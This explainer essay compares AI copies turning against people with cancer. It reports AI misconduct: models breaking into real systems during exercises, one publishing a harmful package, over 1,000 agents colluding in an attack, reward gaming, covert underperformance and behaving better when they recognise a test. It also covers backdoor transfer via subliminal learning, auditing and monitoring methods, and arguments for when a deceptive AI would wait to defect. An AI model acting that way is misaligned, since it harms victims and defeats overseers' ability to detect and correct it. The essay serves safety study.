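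Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins, on average, nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. A reward used in training caused this. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

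The habit then appeared outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. It retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell sharply in GPT-5.4. But according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit. OpenAI therefore gave it an instruction never to talk about goblins.

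OpenAI's own reward produced the model's fondness for goblins, and OpenAI's training process passed it on. Copies with the habit had not multiplied faster than the rest. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the habit. A developer decides which outputs to train on, but may not know everything those outputs will pass on.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A word filter can find goblins. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from training data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Later researchers have repeated the basic experiment many times:

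1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

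The student often says "cat", but how often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained through the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when training could freely change all of the student's weights.

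Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from a similar contrast that the effect is a by-product of adapters. That now looks too strong, because Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait, though it needs far more data, and another team has since observed this in a small model. Nief and colleagues' finding about context may prove more useful. They fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with the model's standard opening instruction in place. The student then mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers with that instruction and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before fine-tuning.

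In the 2025 experiments, the trait passed only between models built from the same base. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a love of owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that raising a certain weight in one model makes both "owl" and the number 87 more likely. A teacher inclined towards owls will then write 87 slightly too often. Training a student built from the same model to write 87 more often raises the same weight, so the student also comes to favour owls. In an unrelated model, the weights that favour 87 may have nothing to do with owls.

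The same reasoning works for all the weights at once. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and δ a small change. Let *J* be the table showing how much each weight affects the model's outputs on number lists. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is *s* = η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is a small positive number that sets the step's size. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

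*s* · δ = η|*J*δ|² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the lists contain. This result doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, and it doesn't hold if the student starts somewhere other than θ₀.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small research models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had started from different random weights and their original training text had come in a different order, the share was 19 per cent and the median gain was 0.8 points.

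Dubiński and colleagues showed that models can pass on more than simple preferences. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's numbers, which contained neither names nor French, answered in French to 23.5 per cent of such prompts and to none that contained a man's name. Other students, trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent. In both experiments the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the finished text. A developer who collects only text would not have these probabilities. But one skill, counting letters, passed through ordinary text. The student's accuracy rose from 27 to 60 per cent, compared with the teacher's 95 per cent.

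The French experiment matters most for safety, because a model can inherit a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular prompt triggers it. The cat experiment is more relevant to the comparison with cancer. The teacher's preference for cats came entirely from an instruction in its context, with no change to its weights, but the student acquired the preference through changes to its own weights. Training can therefore turn a temporary difference between copies into a lasting one, but only if someone chooses a copy's outputs as training data. In these experiments every example came from a teacher with the trait, whereas one misbehaving session would supply only a tiny fraction of a real training set. A tendency shared by all copies is much more likely to be passed on.

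### Descent and repeated production

A steady stream of misbehaving copies may look like something that breeds, even if each one arises separately. Suppose a deployment produces *F* new defecting copies each day because certain contexts trigger a flaw in the shared weights. Each of these copies lasts one day and, through its notes or messages, leads on average to *b* defecting copies the next day. If *N*(*t*) is the number on day *t*, then

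*N*(*t* + 1) = *F* + *b* × *N*(*t*).

When *b* is below 1, the number settles at *F*/(1 − *b*), the value where *N* = *F* + *bN*. With *F* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, it rises from 10 to 15, then 17.5, and levels off at 20. Each day, ten of those 20 arise on their own and the other ten follow the example of earlier copies.

The table starts from that level of 20 and shows the average number of defecting copies on the days after an operator acts.

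| Operator's action | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| End all defecting copies and delete what they left, once | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Stop copies influencing later ones (*b* = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct the flaw in the weights (*F* = 0) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Removing the existing copies achieves very little, because new ones keep appearing and the number is back above 19 within five days. In an established tumour, by contrast, *F* is close to zero because new cancers seldom start, but *b* is slightly above 1, so growth comes from the cells already there. If a surgeon could remove all of them, the tumour would be gone.

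The value of *b* depends on how many later copies read what a defecting copy left and how likely each is to follow it. If five sessions read a note and each has a 10 per cent chance of taking up the behaviour, *b* is 0.5. If 100 sessions read the same note, *b* is 10, and the behaviour spreads tenfold a day until there are no more sessions to affect. An operator who gives many copies one shared memory can therefore cause a behaviour to spread that would otherwise die out, even if the copies themselves don't change.

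### Who does the selecting?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects selection to shape AI whether or not individual sessions have offspring. He restates Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that "retention does not require reproduction". Later systems only have to resemble earlier ones, as they do whenever developers reuse a design, a dataset or a successful rival's methods. Competition then determines which systems spread. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to win business, and other companies copy it. Over many rounds, Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to become deceptive and power-seeking, even if nobody intended this.

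Hendrycks's argument is about competing products and does not depend on any session leaving a successor. It could be right even if nothing like a tumour ever develops among the copies of one model.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two kinds of scenario. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. They warn that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

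The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes evidence from Tierra, a digital world from more than 30 years ago in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that saved resources by leaving out the copying instructions and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and further parasites evolved to exploit the first ones. Nobody had programmed these changes, but Tierra's programs could already copy themselves, which a session of a language model ordinarily cannot do.

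Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect AI to evolve faster than living things because it could inherit acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms, but an AI system could write what it has learned into the files or weights that its successors use. It could also improve itself by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The cat experiment supports the claim about inheritance, at least when a person arranges the training.

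The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is much further off. In a 2025 paper (abstract in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026), he and Simon Friederich compare today's AI development to domestication, since developers and customers decide which systems to keep and mostly want obedient ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this comparison to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. The agents' success in reproducing depends largely on coding tests that people chose, even though the process looks like open-ended evolution.

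Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that cattle breeders select for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a model escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. The chess example is less reassuring about agents that can write files and send messages. In openly released models, which anyone can copy and alter, Müller and his co-authors see something close to an ecosystem, while Boudry sees the work of many breeders with different tastes, as with medieval crops. The family trees of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face fit Boudry's description better so far, since people make most of the changes.

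Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. Arithmetic supports this, since a flaw that shows up once in 100,000 sessions has about a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden through 10,000 tests. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request or by breaking into other machines. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that they could make an ecosystem possible. Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be dangerous and supports measures to prevent it.

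Boudry's account fits the present better, because people now control nearly all the copying. But it is less reassuring about what they are selecting for, since a developer who keeps the model with the best test results may unknowingly favour one that behaves well only in tests.

### What would show selection among copies?

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's reasoning beyond biology, gives a way to measure selection:

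Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/w̄.

Suppose ten of 100 instruction files recommend a forbidden shortcut. *z* is 1 for a file that recommends the shortcut and 0 for a file that doesn't, *w* is the number of copies made of each file, and a bar marks an average. The left side of the equation is the change in the share of files that recommend the shortcut. The first term on the right measures selection, and the second measures changes during copying.

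Suppose each file with the shortcut leaves three copies and every other file leaves one. The next generation has 120 files, 30 of them with the shortcut, so the share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. All 15 points come from the first term. If someone edits the shortcut out of a third of those 30 files, 20 still have it and the share is about 17 per cent. The second term accounts for that loss of roughly 8 points.

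The equation in this form assumes that every new file has a parent. If many sessions face the same impossible task and arrive at the same shortcut independently, the shortcut's share can rise without selection. To tell whether a shortcut was inherited or arrived at independently, an investigator needs to know which file came from which. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of this for prompts, memories, tools and adapters.

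An operator could also test whether notes pass on misbehaviour by clearing the inherited notes from a randomly chosen half of its projects and leaving the rest unchanged. If misbehaviour returned to its old level in the cleared half as soon as new sessions started, the shared weights and tasks would be producing it afresh. If it stayed lower there, the notes had been passing it on. To show selection as well, the operator would have to find that notes encouraging the misbehaviour left more successors than other notes because of the behaviour they caused.

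Boudry sets a similar standard for deception. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness would have to be inherited and help them reproduce. The goblin habit does not meet this standard, because a training reward favoured the goblins. The conventions in the Hugging Face incident do not meet it either, because outlasting their inventors does not show that they outcompeted rivals. The self-copying experiments come closer, because they provide a way to reproduce without a customer's or developer's approval. They would be evidence of selection if some escaped copies left more successors than others because of something they had inherited, such as a note on how to avoid detection.

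## What can developers see in a model that doctors cannot see in a body?

To trace how misbehaviour passes between copies, developers need records of what each copy read and wrote. A company that runs a model can keep those records for every session. It can also read every weight and measure what the model computes as it runs. Doctors have nothing so complete for the cells of a body. The last premise of the argument from cancer is that the people in charge cannot see a change until it has grown. That premise therefore looks weaker for AI copies than for tumours, though how much weaker depends on what developers can learn from this data.

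### Four kinds of access

Developers can read a model's weights in full. The closest medical equivalent is sequencing a tumour's DNA, usually from a biopsy, a small piece of tissue removed with a needle or blade. A biopsy can miss a clone growing a centimetre away. But doctors are better at interpreting their data. An oncologist who finds a broken *TP53* gene knows roughly what effects to expect, whereas nobody can tell what a single weight in a language model does by looking at it.

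While a copy runs, software can also save its activations, the intermediate results of its calculations, without disturbing it. Single-cell sequencing gives biologists something similar by measuring which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. But the standard methods break the cells open, so biologists can't see what each cell would have done next.

A transcript records all of a model's input and output in a session, including its tool use and any written reasoning. Cells leave no such record, so although biologists can work out part of a tumour's family tree from the mutations its cells share, they cannot work out which signals reached a particular cell months earlier.

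Of the tools developers have, replay has the weakest counterpart in medicine. A developer can restart a session from any saved point, as the AI Security Institute did with the worst run of its exercise, and change one thing at a time. A doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier point in the illness and try another drug. The best substitute is to grow samples of the tumour in dishes and treat each one differently.

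Replaying a session can show that its transcript is misleading. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents, separate from the Institute's, in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. A configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. In one incident, an unreleased research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped the attack. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original transcript had made its judgement look better than it was.

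In another of the incidents, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation while it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside machines installed. In about 1 per cent of its actions, its reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign that the internet was real. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the transcript by itself to fresh sessions of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. Sessions with the same weights could recognise the evidence, so the long context must have made it harder for the original session to do so.

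Developers can also return to an earlier point in training, because they save the weights at intervals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits and continued from an earlier set of weights.

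Only whoever runs the model has all this access. A developer that publishes its model's weights can still read those weights, but it does not see activations or transcripts from copies on other people's machines.

### What a blood test for cancer finds

Doctors would like a test that finds tumours anywhere in the body before they cause symptoms. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and the chemical tags on these fragments form different patterns from the tags on DNA from healthy cells. The Galleri test, made by the American company GRAIL, looks for these patterns. In a trial with England's National Health Service, researchers took blood once a year for three years from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77. They tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of these people and stored the rest.

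Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report the results of 197,146 tests:

| Test result | Cancer diagnosed within 12 months | No cancer diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 937 | 864 |
| Negative | 2,114 | 193,231 |

The test detected 937 of 3,051 cancers, or 31 per cent. It found 89 per cent of liver and bile duct cancers but only 2.5 per cent of melanomas. Only 0.45 per cent of people without cancer tested positive, but these false alarms made up nearly half of all positive results because so few participants had cancer. Before a test, the odds that a participant had a cancer that doctors would diagnose within the year were about 1 to 64. A positive result was 69 times as likely in someone with cancer as in someone without, so it raised the odds to just over even.

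Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report that the trial did not achieve its main aim of reducing the number of cancers that doctors find late. Across 12 types of cancer, the rate of stage III and IV diagnoses was 1.03 times as high in the tested group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14. Stage IV cancers were 14 per cent less common in that group, but the confidence interval for this result only just reaches no difference, and stage III cancers were more common. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, quotes an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose answer to whether the test was ready for screening whole populations was "an unambiguous 'no'".

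Even the most ambitious test of its kind misses about two cancers in three. Such a test depends on material that the cancer sheds, whereas a developer has the whole file of a model's weights from the start, including any flaw in them.

### One inspection for every copy

Mutations differ between patients' tumours and between parts of the same tumour. If it costs *C* to examine one tumour properly, examining *N* of them costs about *N* × *C*. Copies of a model share their weights, so one inspection costing *C* covers all *N* copies, at *C*/*N* each. A $10 million audit (an invented figure) would cost one cent per session if the model went on to run a billion sessions, whereas few hospitals could spend that much on understanding one tumour.

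Doctors have the same advantage with inherited mutations. One blood sample can show that a child carries the *RB1* mutation behind hereditary retinoblastoma, and the result holds for nearly every cell in the child's body.

Inspection tools built for one model may also work on versions that others have adapted from it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with tools that translate a model's activations into text. The test used three versions of each of four models, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Tools built for the original models, applied unchanged, produced the secret word at between 14 and 27 per cent of positions in the text. Building a new tool for each version would have taken more resources than the audit. These versions differed from their originals only by a small adapter,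 so the tools might well fail on more heavily retrained models.

Developers can check the weights of every copy by inspecting one set, but they have to look for faults in a copy's context, such as a harmful line in a file of notes, project by project. Sharing weights also makes a missed fault in them more serious, because every copy has it.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise something about a session from its activations. Suppose researchers want to know when an agent has just read a web page with hidden instructions planted by an attacker. They run the model on many pages, some with planted instructions and some without, and save the activations each time. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but imagine there are only two, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

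- Pages with planted instructions give (3, 1) and (4, 2).
- Clean pages give (1, 3) and (0, 2).

The probe combines the numbers into a score, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the planted pages and close to 0 for the clean ones. It doesn't change the model's own weights. Suppose training gives *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −1 and *b* = 0. Both planted pages then score 2, for a probability of 0.88, and both clean pages score −2, for a probability of 0.12. A new page that gives (2.5, 2) scores 0.5, for a probability of 0.62, and the operator has to decide whether that is high enough to investigate.

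Because all copies use the same weights, *x*₁ and *x*₂ carry the same information in every copy, so one probe works in every session and adds very little computation.

A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. If the planted pages in the training examples were longer than the clean ones, the probe might only have learned to detect long pages. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which covers this kind of attack, notes more generally that an accurate probe shows the activations contain a predictive signal but not what the signal represents.

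### Turning activations into text

A probe answers one question that somebody thought to ask beforehand. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a more open-ended method, the natural language autoencoder. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain, it needs two further models that start out as duplicates of the one under study. One turns an activation *h* into a short written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

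|*h* − *ĥ*|²,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes for a poor reconstruction, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. In the finished versions, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

The descriptions are somewhat connected to what the model does next. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as its rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned it back into an activation and used the difference to nudge the model. When the nudge was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

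The formula rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, even if they are false. Some contain inventions, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch that error by checking the transcript, but has no comparable record for checking a description of the model's motives.

### Hunting for a planted secret

To test whether inspection works, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known exercise, from 2025, in which three of four teams discovered that a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden objective to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. The objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe.

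That result is encouraging, but an auditor may not have such good leads in a real case. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tools that had worked on this model before led the auditor back to the training data that caused its habits. With a natural language autoencoder but no access to that data, AI agents acting as auditors identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

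Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test on 56 models they had built, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not readily disclose. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle bias towards Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

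With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool had the model continue a wide variety of text openings outside the usual chat format, and raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse, partly because their noisy output led it to pursue false leads.

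The highest success rate of 2026 comes from fine-tuning a limited part of a model to reveal hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The seven were chosen from 13 because they showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The result therefore applies to faults that appear readily once someone knows the trigger.

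Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since researchers put them in with brief, narrow training that leaves clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the names "max" and "min" in the code were changed to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30.

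Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier audits. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them as cause and effect. Running the edited prompt shows directly whether the behaviour changes, which suggests that replay is currently more useful for finding causes than looking inside the model.

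### Searching 481 million transcripts

Developers can also search transcripts of what a model has done. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security exercises and found three incidents. The search had left out a set of transcripts from sessions that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic searched those in August and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

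Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. A Claude model reviewed all of the flagged transcripts. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, Anthropic reported in September.

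The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so fewer than one flagged transcript in a million belonged to a serious incident. A medical test with that record would be useless, because every positive result leads to scans and perhaps a biopsy. A flagged transcript leads only to another automated reading. Medical researchers can also look back, as the Galleri researchers kept the untested blood for later study, but a stored sample covers only one moment in a patient's year, while a transcript covers the whole session.

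The search is good evidence that Anthropic's models had not broken into other outside systems in those sessions. It is much weaker evidence about misconduct that doesn't involve the internet, which the first scan was not designed to catch. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

Developers can also have a transcript without having read it. The fourth incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months. Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from its riskier tests, and only after the fact.

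### Faults that appear only in some contexts

Transcripts and activations show what a model did or computed only in contexts that someone has already tried. Anthropic had audited its models before release, partly by reading their activations, and says those audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tested them on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real. The tendency was presumably already in the weights, but the tests had not brought it out.

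In principle, developers could find such a tendency by reading the weights, without the context that triggers it, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large model. Even with the full transcript and activations from the incident, Anthropic could not establish what Mythos 5 had "believed". The model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions, but in 44 of them the text produced from its activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and says it generally trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience with them.

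A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, whereas a cancer cell doesn't behave better during a biopsy. Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in activations from sessions where the model hadn't said it was being tested. They appeared 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive behaviour and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The method can produce false results, so the contrast between tests and real use is more trustworthy than any single figure.

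More realistic tests help to some extent. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace in which three Claude models could not reliably tell genuine tasks from the Institute's own records of real use. The models could still pick out the alignment tests when asked to, so they now recognised the tests by the task rather than the surroundings. None of them sabotaged the research they were given, but that would be stronger evidence if they had been unable to recognise the tests.

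### Is the growth still hidden?

Both cancer and misbehaviour among a model's copies can grow unseen, but developers' ability to inspect the copies changes the likely reasons. A tumour escapes notice partly because it is small and buried among healthy cells. If an operator keeps complete logs, a misbehaving copy is recorded as fully as any other. The operator can count sessions, trace messages and see which notes were passed on, starting with the first. When growth does go unseen, as with the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before the Hugging Face attack, this is more likely because nobody was looking or because the copies were running on machines the operator couldn't see.

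Developers have every number in the file but often can't tell which ones will matter, or in what context, so a flaw can stay hidden. A tumour becomes easier to find as it grows, but a flaw in frozen weights stays the same size and has no visible effect until the right context triggers it, possibly in thousands of sessions on the same day. Because the weights don't change, a developer can examine the same file again next year with better tools, while a tumour that doctors missed this year will have acquired new mutations by then.

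## Would AI defections begin small, early and alone, as tumours do?

A tumour begins with a single cell, whose descendants usually take years to threaten the body. If copies of an AI model turned against people in the same way, a few would do so well before the rest, and developers could learn from them while the damage was still small. This reasoning assumes that there are enough copies to make an early defection likely, that the copies defect independently, and that the first defectors don't wait until they are sure to succeed.

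*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the blogger titotal (2024), gives perhaps the fullest version of the argument. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the monsters before his team is ready. If there are many scheming AIs, titotal argues, some will be foolish, and the most overconfident will attack first, fail and alert everyone.

### Rare events in large numbers

As with cells, the chance that at least one of *N* independent copies defects, if each does so with probability *p*, is

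1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is one in a million, the chance of at least one defection is about 63 per cent for a million copies and 95 per cent for three million. When *p* is small, this chance is very close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, which depends only on *N* × *p*. A model that is a thousand times less likely to defect will therefore produce its first defection just as soon if it runs a thousand times as many sessions.

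If copies defect independently, the early cases will also be few. If the model runs a million sessions a day, one copy will defect per day on average, and ten or more should defect on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Investigators would have plenty of time to study the first cases before facing many at once.

### When copies fail together

Let *r* be the correlation between two copies. It is 0 if one copy's defection makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if the two always do the same thing. The variance of the number of defections, which measures how widely that number swings, is then

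*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent copies. The part inside accounts for correlation, and it includes *N* − 1 because each copy can fail together with each of the others.

With a million copies and a *p* of one in 10,000, the expected number of defections is 100 whatever the correlation. If *r* is 0, the variance is about 100 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, so on most days there would be between 80 and 120 defections. If *r* is 0.01, the term in brackets is about 10,000, the variance is about a million and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

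Since the number of defections can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 1,000 around an average of 100 means long periods with few or no defections and occasional days with very many. Suppose that on one day in 100 every copy meets an input that triggers a flaw, and 1 per cent of them defect. There would then be 10,000 defections on that day and none on the other 99, which gives the same average of 100 and an *r* of about 0.01. An operator who watched this model for 30 days would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no defections.

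Shared weights raise *r* because they make copies respond alike to the same input. Shared contexts raise it further because many copies then receive that input at the same time. Thousands of agents may read the same instruction file or web page, or receive exercises with the same defect, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Varied tasks lower *r* because a trigger then reaches only a few copies at once. Different model versions also lower it because an input that triggers one version may not affect another.

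The agents at OpenAI show how strong a common cause can be. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how more than 1,000 agents could be involved without one of them informing a human. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of informing a human, the probability that none would do so would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Their silence must have had a common source, whether in the weights, the exercises or the messages they all read. But at least one agent refused to join the attack, so they weren't perfectly alike.

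Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three outside investigators of the incident, discussed this likeness with Dwarkesh Patel in the *Ajeya Cotra* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel compared the agents to "one guy, really" and argued that a wider range of models would make it more likely that one of them reports a conspiracy. Cotra agreed that one copy's behaviour is strong evidence about the others. She doubted that openly released models could keep the leading ones in check, because she expects the open models to be much less capable.

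Correlated defections can still give early warning. Suppose one model in 100 has a flaw that makes 1 per cent of its sessions defect in everyday use. If each model runs a million sessions, the average number of defections and the spread across models are the same as in the example of the one bad day. But a flawed model's first 1,000 sessions will almost certainly include a defection, because its trigger comes up often. The dangerous flaws are those with a rare trigger that reaches many copies together.

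### Why a copy might wait

A mutated cell divides as soon as its mutation lets it, because it can't foresee that the immune system will be weaker next year and wait until then. An AI copy that understands its situation might wait to defect until oversight is weaker.

Cotra made an early case for this in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on Cold Takes. She imagines a model called Alex that knows how its developers train it and how they think. While humans control its rewards, Alex does best by deliberately appearing safe while secretly manipulating them where it can. Its good behaviour would then be little evidence of what it would do once humans had lost that control.

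Suppose a copy would succeed with probability *a* if it acted now and *b* if it acted later, and that *k* is the probability that it, or a successor with the same aim, will still be around to act. Waiting is the better choice when

*k* × *b* > *a*.

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the copy should wait whenever *k* is above 0.2. If a copy expects developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, its *k* is low and it has a reason to gamble now.

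Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that similarity among AIs would remove a reason to defect early. In the discussion under *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, he points out that a deceptive AI might strike too early for fear that its developers will replace it or that a rival AI will strike first. Neither fear applies if its successors and rivals share its goals and can coordinate with it. The AIs can all wait for the best moment, and people are much less likely to recover from a simultaneous defection.

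One commenter objected that identical systems might not coordinate, because they could still come into conflict if each had selfish goals. The commenter also doubted that AIs would save their deception for a takeover. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, as human swindlers do. A model might also be deceptive long before it is good at hiding its deception. Hubinger replied that developers should catch such a model in training and never deploy it. The commenter would count catching it as a warning too, but Hubinger compared this to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory, which is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

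Another participant separated three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. All three might improve gradually. But if AIs became good at deception and at judging their chances before they could take over, the first serious attempt would probably succeed, because none would try until they were ready. If the ability to judge their chances came last, overconfident AIs would try too early.

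titotal's simulations concern this third ability. In the simplest, 1,000 scheming AIs each guess how many years of preparation they need for, say, an 80 per cent chance of victory. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because only the lowest guess matters. With ten AIs it most often comes at about 7.5 years, and with three there is a reasonable chance that it comes on time.

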